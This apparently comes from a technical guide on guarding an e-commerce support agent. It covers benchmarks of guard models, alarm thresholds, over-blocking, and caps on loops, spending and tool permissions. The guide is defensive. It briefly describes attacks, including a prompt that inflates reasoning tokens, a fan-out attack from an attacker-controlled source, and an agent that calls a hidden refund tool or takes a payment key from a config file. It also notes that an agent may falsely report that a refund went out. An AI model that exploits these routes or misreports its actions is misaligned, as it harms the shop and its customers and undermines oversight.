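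Small classifiers can work well when they are trained for the task. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared a 270-million-parameter classifier trained for African languages with ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter guard model. The smaller model was competitive across ten African languages at much lower cost.

But a classifier reliably detects only the categories it was trained on. Waibl and colleagues ran a commercial service called analyze-text once on their harmful prompts. It caught 93% of those with sexual content and 90% of those involving hate speech or self-harm, but only 13% of those that invaded someone's privacy and 7% of those about hacking, probably because its categories don't include privacy or hacking. To add a category, the vendor has to collect new examples and retrain the model, which is slow for a company that changes its policy every month.

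### Guard models

The runtime sends a guard model a message, often with the agent's reply, and the model generates a short verdict. These are the latest versions of four of the main open guard models.

| Guard model | Parameters | Policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | Fixed categories | Safe, or unsafe with the categories |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Fixed categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
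| Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM) | 8 billion | Built-in criteria or the developer's own | Yes or no to one criterion |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 21 billion | The developer's own, in the prompt | A verdict with an explanation |

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still lists Llama Guard 4 as the latest Llama Guard model. It accepts images as well as text. Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard date from 2025. According to *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters per token, so it needs less compute than its size suggests.

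The last two models in the table take a written policy as input at run time. A developer can change the rule by editing a sentence, or write a rule that no vendor would include, such as "the message has nothing to do with the shop's products or orders". This suits off-topic filters, since the shop itself defines what is on topic. Such a filter can wrongly flag a greeting or a story about a birthday present, so it is usually better to respond with a polite question than to refuse.

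Developers who write their own criteria for Granite Guardian can block acceptable text by mistake. The model outputs "yes" when the text meets the criterion, and the software described in *GraniteGuardian*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, treats "yes" as a violation. The criterion "the reply is polite" would therefore block every polite reply. The model can also reason before it answers, which takes longer.

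Version 4.1, from April 2026, is mainly better at following detailed criteria. According to IBM's own figures, reproduced by Ollama (a tool for running models locally), balanced accuracy at judging whether a text meets several constraints rose from 0.46 in version 3.3 to 0.84. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the older version was no better than chance at this task. On ordinary safety tests, the new version did slightly worse (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

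A general language model can do the same job when prompted with a question, but its accuracy can depend heavily on the wording. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on four models. GPT-5.2 judged 93.9% of texts correctly with a three-sentence prompt and 86.1% with a longer one that described a moderation system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer prompt, scoring 84.5% compared with 74.5% for the shorter one.

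### How the guard models compare

Most published comparisons of filters come from people who built one of the models compared. BELLS-O is an exception, because none of its three researchers sells filters. They collected 1,100 harmful prompts (100 in each of 11 categories) and 300 harmless ones, and ran each filter five times. In the figures below, which are for judging prompts, the miss rate is the share of harmful prompts a filter let through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

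| Filter | Miss rate | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 6.9% | 0.3% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 29.6% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 with a short question | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |

The best guard models matched the best general models and were several times faster. Size mattered little, since the smallest Qwen3Guard missed a quarter as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard 4, which is twenty times larger. Some of Llama Guard 4's misses occurred because the MLCommons categories it uses don't cover plagiarism, spam and similar matters, and it caught 47% of those prompts. Gaps in the categories don't explain all of its misses, since it caught only 42% of hate speech, which the list covers.

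On a separate set of 1,000 harmful responses, Qwen3Guard 8B missed 4.2% and Llama Guard 4 missed 17.7%. Several models did better on responses than on prompts, perhaps because harmful instructions are easier to recognize than a request for them. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, missed 35.4% of the harmful prompts but only 7.9% of the harmful responses.

A filter can score higher on test texts written by a related model. In the first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful texts, but Waibl and colleagues noticed that an uncensored Mistral model had written some of them. After another model paraphrased those texts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much.

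The false positive rates in the table are almost certainly too low for a real shop. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline texts and did not test agents or real traffic. In BELLS-O, an older guard model called WildGuard flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested the same model on a different dataset and found a false positive rate of 13.1% and a miss rate of 10.9%.

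Granite Guardian 3.3 varied even more. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Granite Guardian flagged 54.9% of 532 texts labeled safe in BeaverTails, a public dataset. The paper's own classifier, a rival to Granite Guardian, flagged 47.4% of the same texts. Since two unrelated filters each flagged about half of the "safe" texts, the labels are probably part of the problem. Filters also do worse against people who adapt to them than on any fixed test set.

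### Other languages and other rules

Guard models usually perform best in English. Llama Guard 3, for example, was trained in eight languages, according to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*, and Dutch, Polish and Turkish are not among them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a filter can score well in English but much worse in other languages, and that some filters rate a text as less safe simply because it is not in the Latin alphabet. So when a customer writes in Arabic, a filter may raise more false alarms and also miss more harmful content.

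The size of the gap between English and other languages varies. In *AfriGuard*, the filters did better in English than in the African languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human judges, found that safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English. However, it tested the safety of models' answers rather than separate filters.

BabelSafe tested filters on texts covering 13 language settings, which people generated in each language from local rules rather than translating from English. Three filters caught a smaller share of requests phrased as professional enquiries than of plainly worded requests that broke a rule. The share fell from 44% to 4% for Qwen3Guard 8B, from 30% to 16% for Llama Guard 4, and from 94% to 72% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

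The main cause is probably the rules, not the languages. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the rule that applied to each text, while the fixed-category models judged without it. Many rules also concern duties in developing and deploying AI, which no general list of harms includes. Zhao and colleagues built their own guard model on the same rules, and its scores on plain requests barely differed between languages. Their test is therefore weak evidence of how Qwen3Guard would handle ordinary abuse in Turkish, but it suggests that a shop with unusual rules should choose a model that accepts rules as input.

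### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages and 1% of them are bad. A filter catches 95% of the bad messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 95 of the 100 bad messages and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so only about a third of its 293 flags are correct.

In general, let *p* be the share of messages that are bad, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

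$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

If 10% of messages were bad, 84% of the same filter's alarms would be correct, but if only 0.1% were bad, fewer than 5% would be. At the original 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for 90% of alarms to be correct.

Published tests can rarely confirm a false alarm rate that low. Qwen3Guard's strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but with so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 1.3%. At 1.3%, the shop would get about 129 false alarms for its 95 correct ones. Tests also contain a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts than a shop receives. In BELLS-O, 79% of the prompts were harmful, so nearly every alarm was correct.

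Whether one correct alarm in three is good enough depends on what the shop does with flagged messages. Having a person review them saves most of the work, since that person reads 293 messages instead of 10,000. But if the shop closes the account of everyone the filter flags, two innocent customers lose their accounts for every guilty one.

### Moving the threshold

Many detectors return a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold at which a message is flagged. A guard model that answers in words can also supply a score, which is the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe". Lowering the threshold catches more bad messages but also flags more messages that are acceptable. The table continues the example, with invented rates for the other two thresholds.

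| Threshold | Bad messages caught | Acceptable messages flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 of 100 | 30 of 9,900 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 95 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 99 of 100 | 792 of 9,900 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 15 more bad messages but flags 168 more acceptable ones, or about 11 for each extra bad message caught. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only 4 more and flags another 594, or about 149 for each. So 0.5 is the best of the three if missing a bad message is between 11 and 149 times as bad as flagging an acceptable one. Missing a bad message does more harm in some categories than in others, so each category should have its own threshold. For example, the shop can tolerate a rude message, but not one that reveals where a customer lives.

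Vendors often present the filter's threshold as named settings. Google Cloud offers relaxed, balanced and strict levels, which developers can also set for individual categories. Qwen3Guard has strict and loose modes. Switching from strict to loose raised the 8B model's miss rate on the BELLS-O prompts from 5.1% to 17.7%, without reducing false alarms, since strict mode had none. Loose mode may help on less clear-cut texts. *RealGuard* (2026) scored both modes on five sets of model responses, using a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Strict mode did better on three sets and loose mode on two.

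A filter's score of 0.8 doesn't reliably mean an 80% chance that the text is bad. In *Safety-Flag*, the average gap between a filter's confidence and its actual accuracy was between 8 and 18 percentage points for four guard models, and 21 points for general models. It is safer to choose the threshold by labeling a few hundred of the shop's own messages and checking the filter's results on them.

### Over-blocking

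Over-blocking means too many false positives, often because a filter reacts to alarming words regardless of the writer's intent. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of guard models for text, images and sound, found them too sensitive to superficial wording. For example, a filter might block a customer who asks whether a knife can cut through bone but only wants to make soup.

A content filter can still flag acceptable requests when it is given the policy. BabelSafe pairs each request that breaks a rule with a similar one that mentions the same harmful thing for an acceptable purpose. With the rule in its prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 27% of the acceptable requests.

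Unusual formatting is another trigger for false alarms. Waibl and colleagues also tested harmless requests written in forms that attackers often use. Half of the specialised detectors flagged more than 50% of these, while the median for general models was 14%. Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks.

Customers often just leave when a filter wrongly blocks their messages, so over-blocking can go unnoticed for longer than a leak. The shop can look for over-blocking by reading a sample of blocked messages every week. It can also keep a test set of acceptable messages that contain alarming words, and require any new filter or threshold to pass it before going live.

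### Filtering before, alongside or during the answer

If a filter on the customer's message takes 0.2 seconds and the main model takes 2 seconds, running them in sequence takes 2.2 seconds and running them in parallel takes 2. OpenAI recommends running them in sequence when starting the agent before the filter finishes is too costly or risky, and in parallel when speed matters more than some wasted work. The filter in the example flags about 3% of messages, so running it in parallel would waste few model calls.

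If the model starts before the filter has finished and the filter then rejects the input, the model's text can be discarded without harm, but a refund may already have gone out. The runtime can prevent this by letting the model start at once but holding its first tool call until the filter has finished. Filtering delays also add up over a task. An agent that takes five rounds, with a 0.19-second check before and after each model call, spends 1.9 seconds on filtering.

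Answers are harder to filter because most chat products stream them, showing each word as the model generates it. If a filter needs the whole answer, the customer may have read it before the check finishes. Holding back the answer until it has been checked avoids this but makes the product feel slow. A compromise is to check and release one sentence at a time, though this can miss harm that only appears when sentences are read together. Deleting text already on the screen works for an insult, but not for a home address, because the customer may already have seen it.

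Some guard models check an answer while it is being generated. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version, which is somewhat less accurate than the ordinary one. The 8B model averaged 80.4 in the streaming version and 83.6 in the ordinary one, according to the Qwen team's own figures, reproduced in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026). A streaming filter also scores each answer repeatedly, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. To limit these, one rule in *HaloGuard 2.0* flags an answer only if a single running score reaches 0.91 or three in a row reach 0.86.

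An agent can avoid much of this problem because nobody reads a tool call while the agent is writing it. The runtime can wait for the complete text of an email and filter it before executing `send_email`.

### Why a text filter judges actions poorly

A content filter would pass the 900-euro refund, because the harm depends on the price of the order and not on the wording of the call. It could also pass a command that deletes every file in the folder holding the only copy of the customer database. That command may differ from a routine deletion of temporary files only in the folder name, and the filter can't determine from the name what the folder holds.

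The harm an action does also depends on whether someone can undo it. Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that Llama Guard's verdict on a destructive command depends on the surrounding text, not on whether the deletion is permanent. The runtime can discard a bad sentence and ask the model for another, but a new answer doesn't restore deleted files or recall an email. A command that looks dangerous may be harmless if a backup exists.

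A filter is still useful for the text inside a tool call, such as the body of an email. Arguments such as the recipient, the amount and the folder need rules attached to the tool itself, because the tool can look up what an order cost and who placed it.

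## Limits on iterations, time and spending

Suppose the shop's order database is down, so `look_up_order` keeps returning "try again later" and the agent keeps calling it. Each call is well formed and harmless on its own, and contains nothing a content filter would flag. But the agent may make thousands of them, and each one costs money and keeps the customer waiting. The runtime can prevent this by limiting how many steps an agent takes, how long it runs and how much it spends.

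OWASP uses the term "unbounded consumption" for the wider problem of applications that lack proper controls on how much computing, time or money they use. According to SC Media, the problem rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications to sixth in the 2026 list.

### Why agents loop

An agent's loop normally ends when the model returns text without a tool call, so whether the loop continues depends on the model's output. This usually works, but in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched published agent projects for loops that nothing else would end, and found several ways an ordinary design can fail.

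One cause of endless loops is retrying after an error. In a project called LiteRAG, the code asks the model for a plan. If it can't parse the plan, it ignores the error and asks again, and it does the same if it parses the plan but rejects it. A model that can't write an acceptable plan will get the same request forever.

Another cause is repeated tool requests. In a project called bisheng, the code calls the model again whenever its last response contains a tool request. Each web search request also adds two messages to the history, so each call is longer than the one before.

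Agents can also keep prompting each other to reply. If the support agent thanks the billing agent, and the billing agent replies that it was happy to help, each message triggers another. Developers often set such conversations to end when one agent writes an agreed word, but the agent may never write it. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), a small model drafted answers to 60 questions, then criticised and revised them. One stopping rule ended the loop when the critic's feedback began with "APPROVED". With this rule, the loops ran for an average of 6.0 rounds, which was also the cap, so it saved practically no rounds.

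### What each limit covers

A turn cap limits how many times the runtime calls the model in one run. It is simple to implement, but turns vary greatly in size. One turn may request 20 tool calls, and a model that reasons before it answers may generate a few hundred tokens in one turn and tens of thousands in the next. SC Media describes an attack that exploits this by adding an instruction to an ordinary question, telling the model to challenge its own reasoning from every angle. The model then generates far more reasoning tokens than the question needs. A turn cap would count this as one turn, so the runtime must also limit the tokens in each response and the total number of tool calls.

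A timeout limits elapsed time and has to cover the whole run, because an agent with a limit of 60 seconds per model call can still run all day. A timeout also stops the wait for a tool that hangs. A turn cap can't do this because the turn count doesn't rise while the runtime waits. However, a timeout may interrupt `issue_refund` after the payment system has accepted the request, so the runtime must check whether the refund went through before it tries again.

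A retry cap limits the attempts at a single operation. When one operation contains another, their caps multiply. Suppose the networking code tries each model call up to three times, the format check allows three attempts at valid JSON, and review by another model allows three drafts. Writing a single email could then take up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls.

A token budget limits the total number of tokens used in a run, and a money budget limits their price plus the cost of paid tools. The runtime should check the budget before each call. It can calculate the most the call could cost from the length of the context and the maximum response length it sets, and refuse the call if too little money is left. If the runtime only checks afterwards, the last call can exceed the budget, or as many as ten calls if ten agents share the budget and work in parallel.

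Some budgets have to cover more than one run. A customer who opens 500 chats may stay within the limits on each chat, so the shop also needs a limit per customer and one for the whole business. Forcepoint, a data security company, recommends separate budgets for API keys, users and teams, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a product from the start-up Portal26 that applies token budgets to single agents, workflows or a whole organisation. The product slows agents that are close to their budget and can pause or stop those that exceed it.

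### What happens at the limit

Most agent frameworks have a turn cap, under different names. Hou and colleagues list `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_turns` in OpenAI's toolkit, `max_iter` in CrewAI and `recursion_limit` in LangGraph, which counts steps in a workflow. In AutoGen, developers choose termination conditions, which can be a maximum number of turns or a test of the latest message. Such a test depends on what the model writes, so it needs a turn limit as well.

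When an agent reaches the limit, OpenAI's toolkit raises an error called `MaxTurnsExceeded`, and LangGraph raises a recursion error. These errors are hard to overlook, but unless the shop's code catches them, the customer gets only a failure message, even if the agent had already found the answer.

A developer can instead have the runtime call the model one last time, without tools, and ask for its best answer. This works well for a research question, where a partial answer is often useful. It is riskier for a refund, because a model that has to finish may falsely claim that the money is on its way. The runtime can check such a claim against its own record of which tools ran. It can also save the agent's state and ask a person whether to continue, which suits long, expensive tasks better than live chats where a customer is waiting.

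Developers should set the cap on iterations themselves, even if the framework has a default. A single default can't suit both a refund that takes a few steps and a research task that takes hundreds, and it may change in a new version of the framework. In one project that Hou and colleagues checked, a default of three iterations was the only thing that stopped an endless loop. Developers can also switch some caps off, but according to LangChain's documentation, doing so may cause an infinite loop.

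### The cost of a growing context

The runtime normally sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Let *c* be the number of tokens in the first call, and *g* the number that each step adds, which includes the model's tool call and the tool's result. The first step reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *g*, and step *k* reads *c* + (*k* − 1)*g*. Over *N* steps, the model reads

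$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl(c + (k-1)g\bigr) = Nc + g\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

The table uses a starting context of 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 tokens per step.

| Steps | Tokens read in the last step | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 |

Increasing the number of steps fivefold, from 20 to 100, multiplies the tokens by 22. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 20 steps cost $0.69 and 100 steps cost $15.45, excluding the model's output. The *N*² term dominates in long runs, so halving the length of the tool results roughly halves the cost of 100 steps, while halving the number of steps cuts it to about a quarter.

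In a similar example from OWASP, quoted by SC Media, the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100. If it rises evenly, the whole session costs about $25. Limits on single requests don't catch this, because each request is small enough to pass.

Caching lowers the price. Many providers charge less for the part of a context that their servers have already processed in a recent call. Let *r* be the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. Each step after the first then pays the full price for only *g* new tokens, and the total, measured in full-price tokens, is

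$$c + (N-1)g + r\left[(N-1)c + g\,\frac{(N-1)(N-2)}{2}\right]$$

If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, a 20-step run costs as much as 41,900 full-price tokens, and a 100-step run as much as 605,900. The longer run is about 88% cheaper than without caching, but it still costs 14 times as much as the shorter one, because caching reduces the *N*² term without removing it. The saving disappears if the cache expires between steps, or if the runtime changes something near the start of the context, such as the time shown in the system prompt. Some providers also charge extra for storing text in the cache.

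This growth can be avoided. In Shrivastava's experiment, the runtime gave the writer the question, the source passages and the latest criticism instead of the whole history. On the 20 questions used for tuning, three rounds used 5,217 tokens and six used 11,281, slightly more than double.

A model's maximum context length also ends a growing loop, but much too late to serve as a budget. In the example above, a model that accepts 200,000 tokens could take 199 steps and read 20 million tokens in total before reaching that limit. If the runtime shortens old messages to save space, the loop may never reach it.

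### Endless loops in published agents

Hou and colleagues collected 6,549 Python projects from GitHub that had at least one star and were built with at least one of eight agent frameworks. They left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. Then they wrote IAL-Scan, a program that examines code without running it.

IAL-Scan first finds the parts of a project that call a model, run a tool, add to the history or decide whether to continue. It links these parts in a graph, which includes connections that a framework makes implicitly, such as passing a tool's result back to the model. It then looks for cycles in the graph and checks whether a limit covers each one. A fixed number of rounds counts as a limit, but an exit that depends on the model's output does not.

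This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered out those that looked safe, which left 74 findings. Two of the researchers read the code for each finding and, after settling a few disagreements, confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The precision, or share of findings that were correct, was 91.9%.

| What repeats | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
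| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 | 2 |
| Nested runs, delegation or an evaluator's feedback | 5 | 4 |

Hou and colleagues also recorded root causes, and most failures had several. All 68 lacked a strong limit. In 28, a tool's result controlled the retries, in 26 the model's output determined when to stop, and in 23 an exit was missing. They judged that 65 of the failures could run up the cost of model calls and that 19 could fill the context.

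LangGraph and AutoGen accounted for 45 of the 68 failures. This may only mean that more projects use them, so it isn't good evidence that they are riskier than other frameworks.

One of the failures was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a blueprint for developers. Shortened, the loop works like this:

```python
while True:
    result = model.invoke(messages)
    if result.tool_calls or result.text:
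        return result
    messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
```

If the model returns nothing usable, the code adds a reminder to the history and tries again. The second attempt probably works in nearly every case. But if something in the conversation makes the model return an empty response every time, the loop never ends, and each reminder makes the next call longer. Replacing `while True` with `for attempt in range(3)` and raising an error after the third attempt would end the loop.

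The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those examined, but the true share could be much higher, because Hou and colleagues measured how many of their findings were correct, not how many failures they missed. They did look for missed failures with two other methods, a coding agent and a model that read the files one by one, and confirmed seven more among the extra alerts. But they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not on the other 6,285.

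IAL-Scan's results also vary between runs. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, the candidates stayed the same, but GPT-5.5 filtered them differently. The number of confirmed failures it kept fell from 68 to 64 and then 60. IAL-Scan covers only Python and cannot find an agent that keeps working without making progress if the code looks normal.

The reviewers confirmed each failure by reading the code, so a confirmed failure is a loop that could run forever. The study doesn't show how often this has happened in use.

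A developer without IAL-Scan could ask a coding agent to look for endless loops. In the comparison, OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 failures, but it raised 140 alerts and hit an error or the three-minute time limit in 75 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 failures are all ones that IAL-Scan found.

### A cap in the wrong place

The main lesson of the study is that a limit somewhere in the code may not cover the loop that repeats. Suppose the shop adds an evaluator, a second model that checks the support agent's emails:

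```python
approved = False
while not approved:
    draft = run_agent(task, max_turns=10)
    approved = evaluator(draft)
```

The agent can take at most ten turns per run, but each time the evaluator rejects its draft, the agent starts again and its count resets to zero. The developer has set no limit on this outer loop, so after 100 rejections the agent may have taken 1,000 turns without ever exceeding its cap.

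A cap on workflow steps won't stop NVIDIA's loop if the loop runs inside a single step, because the count doesn't rise until that step finishes.

An effective bound stops the path that actually repeats, whatever the model outputs. In the evaluator example, a cap of three drafts would do this and, together with the inner cap, would allow at most 30 agent turns and three evaluations. A budget for the whole task would also work if every part of the task drew on it. The runtime would create the budget once and pass what is left to each inner run, so a restart wouldn't refill it. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks do this by default and warn developers about cycles that no limit covers. The same problem arises when one agent delegates work to another, because each new agent may start with a fresh count.

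It can be hard, even for specialists, to tell whether a limit covers a loop. In all six of IAL-Scan's false alarms, the loop had an effective bound that the software didn't detect, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default. A simple test is to replace the model with a stub that always requests another tool, and the evaluator with one that always rejects. If the run doesn't stop by itself, a limit is missing.

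### A $50,000 bill in under an hour

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The incident involved no attacker, but it cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

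Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail, but this is a small AI firm's retelling. In this version, a financial company had the agent look for discrepancies in its ledger. The agent found a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to reformat the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. If this account is right, retrying was unlikely to help, because the value was the same each time.

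By these figures, the agent averaged more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 per call. If they were evenly spread, a ten-minute timeout would still have allowed around 2,500 calls, costing more than $8,000. A cap of 100 calls would have stopped the agent in under half a minute, after it had spent about $330.

An alert on the cloud bill would have come too late, because Amazon's cloud service logs a model call within minutes but adds its cost to the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on the calls themselves. Even a delay of a few minutes would have cost this company thousands of dollars, so the runtime must keep its own running total of spending and stop the agent when the total reaches the limit.

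### An attacker who supplies endless work

An agent can get stuck in a loop without repeating the same step. Forcepoint simulated an attack called agent-tool fan-out, based on a scenario from OWASP's 2026 list. A research agent looks up a topic, and an attacker-controlled source returns a long list of related topics. The agent has instructions to investigate related topics, so it looks those up too, and each lookup returns more topics.

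SC Media reports that an agent without protection made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, while a second agent with three safeguards made one call at a cost of $0.02. The safeguards were a call budget, a limit on recursion depth (how many levels of related topics the agent may follow), and a circuit breaker, which stops the run when tasks multiply too quickly.

The comparison is a vendor's demonstration. Forcepoint got the $10 figure by choosing a price of $0.02 per call and stopping the unprotected agent after 500 calls. The source was also simulated, and Forcepoint has not seen the attack in real use. The demonstration did not measure how often the circuit breaker would stop legitimate research on a subject that really has many subtopics.

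The attack is plausible, and the total number of calls needs a limit because lookups can multiply at each level. If every source lists eight related topics, an agent that follows them for three levels makes 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 lookups. A depth limit of three would permit all of them, and checking for repeated calls wouldn't help because every topic is new.

### Do fixed caps cut off useful work?

Shrivastava objects that a fixed cap does not depend on what the agent is doing, so it lets an agent waste rounds on an easy question and cuts it off in the middle of a hard one. The objection is strongest for long tasks. An agent that updates a large program may need 300 steps, so a cap of 20 would make it useless. The cut-off also wastes the time and money already spent.

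Most of this problem comes from using one cap for every task. If 99% of successful refunds take nine steps or fewer, a cap of 15 will rarely interrupt one, and the program update can have its own cap of 500. Logs from capped runs can be misleading, though, because they contain no successes above the cap. The developer should occasionally let a few runs continue past the cap and see how many finish.

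A generous cap also costs less than it may seem to, as long as endless loops are rare. Suppose a normal run takes 6 steps and reads 27,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, and one run in 1,000 loops until the cap stops it. The loops add an average of 230 tokens to each run with a cap of 20, and 5,150 with a cap of 100, or about 19% of the tokens in a normal run. Many teams would accept that increase to finish more of the hard cases.

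But many agents often loop at the same time. When the order database goes down, for example, every customer's agent may start looping. With a cap of 100, a thousand agents would read 5.15 billion tokens, which costs $15,450 at $3 per million. With a cap of 20, the cost would be $690. This is a good reason to combine generous caps on single runs with a strict hourly budget for the whole shop.

If the runtime pauses an expensive task at the cap to ask a person whether to continue, it should show what the agent has done and spent. The person can then grant another 50 steps. The model shouldn't be able to extend its own limit, because its output would again determine whether the loop stops.

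### Detecting repetition and lack of progress

The runtime can also look for signs that an agent is stuck. The simplest method is to record the tool, arguments and result of each call, and to stop when the same combination appears for, say, the third time. The runtime should count repeats over the last ten or twenty calls, not just consecutive ones, because a stuck agent may alternate between two calls. The comparison should ignore details that change every time, such as timestamps.

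Some repetition is legitimate. An agent waiting for a payment to clear has to check more than once, and the result will be the same until the payment clears. It is better for the runtime to do the checking, for example once a minute for ten minutes, and to call the model only when something changes.

Shrivastava's method applies the same idea to drafts, whose wording changes even when their meaning doesn't. An embedding model turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between a draft's embedding *e<sub>t</sub>* and the previous one is

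$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

A distance of zero means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops when the distance is below 0.06 twice in a row, or after six rounds at most. Requiring two small distances makes it less likely that one minor revision ends the loop too soon.

One of the questions was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera of plants. The drafts grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and 162, while the distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The last two distances were below 0.06, so the loop stopped after the fourth round, though the drafts were still getting longer.

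Shrivastava compared this rule with several others on 60 questions that require combining facts from more than one passage. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the answers produced with six rounds averaged 0.670. The table shows the change from that baseline.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts stop changing in meaning | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
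| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full method, which also has a model judge quality every round | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

On this task, the rule saved 38% of the tokens without a detectable loss of quality, but a plain cap of three rounds saved more. Of the practical rules, stopping after the first draft saved the most tokens and scored highest. The full method used the most, because judging every draft took more tokens than it saved by cutting rounds.

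Revision probably had little chance to help in this task, as Shrivastava acknowledges, because the answers were short and the first draft was often good enough. A small model with 8 billion parameters wrote, criticized and scored the answers, and the scores were too noisy to rule out a small loss of quality from stopping early. The noise also inflates the result in the last row, because picking the highest of six noisy scores gives a better average even if all six drafts are equally good.

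Shrivastava proves only that the loop ends within the maximum number of rounds, which follows directly from the cap. An earlier version of the project claimed that repeated revision must bring the drafts closer and closer to a single final answer, but Shrivastava withdrew this claim because nothing guarantees that a language model behaves that way. In the experiment, the distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of cases.

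The rule also does not test whether an answer is right, so a model that repeats a wrong answer meets it as easily as one that repeats a correct answer. Changing a refund from 40 euros to 400 may barely move the draft's embedding, so the loop could stop just after the model makes that error. An agent that finds something new at every step, like the one in Forcepoint's simulation, may never meet the rule, so only the cap would stop it.

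## Limits on tools and their arguments

A support agent can issue a 900-euro refund on a 40-euro order in a single call, so the runtime also has to limit which tools the agent can use, which arguments it can pass to them, and how much its calls can add up to. These limits apply the principle of least privilege. The agent needs to refund broken orders, but it never needs to refund more than the customer paid.

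### Hiding a tool, refusing a call and withholding the key

Suppose the shop wants the agent to answer questions but not to issue refunds. The runtime can leave `issue_refund` out of the tool descriptions it sends to the model, which also saves tokens. The model will then rarely request the tool, but it can still output the name `issue_refund`, for instance if the name appears in a delivery note that an attacker wrote. If the runtime runs any function the model names, it will issue the refund.

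The runtime can check each tool call against a list of permitted tools and refuse calls to any other tool. Nothing the model writes can override the list, but the check covers only the calls that reach it. An agent that can also run shell commands might find a payment system's key in a configuration file and use it to send a payment request directly.

If the agent has no way to get the payment system's key, the system rejects its requests however they arrive. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which a separate machine authorizes tool calls and a credential broker keeps all secrets off the agent's machine.

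| Measure | The model requests the hidden tool by name | The model tries to reach the payment system through a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the tool | Fails, unless the runtime also checks the name | Fails |
| Refusing the call | Holds | Fails |
| Withholding the key | Holds | Holds |

Keys give only coarse control, though, because a key that permits refunds often permits refunds of any size. If the agent has to issue refunds, the shop needs rules that apply to each one.

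### A layered policy for the support agent

The policy below covers the agent's three tools, in words that a developer would turn into code.

```yaml
default: refuse
look_up_order:
  argument: the order belongs to the logged-in customer
issue_refund:
  precondition: look_up_order has returned this order in this run
  argument: amount plus earlier refunds on the order <= amount paid
  rate: at most 5 refunds per customer in 24 hours
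  total: at most 200 euros per customer in 24 hours
  approval: a person decides if the amount is above 100 euros
send_email:
  argument: the recipient is the address on the order
```

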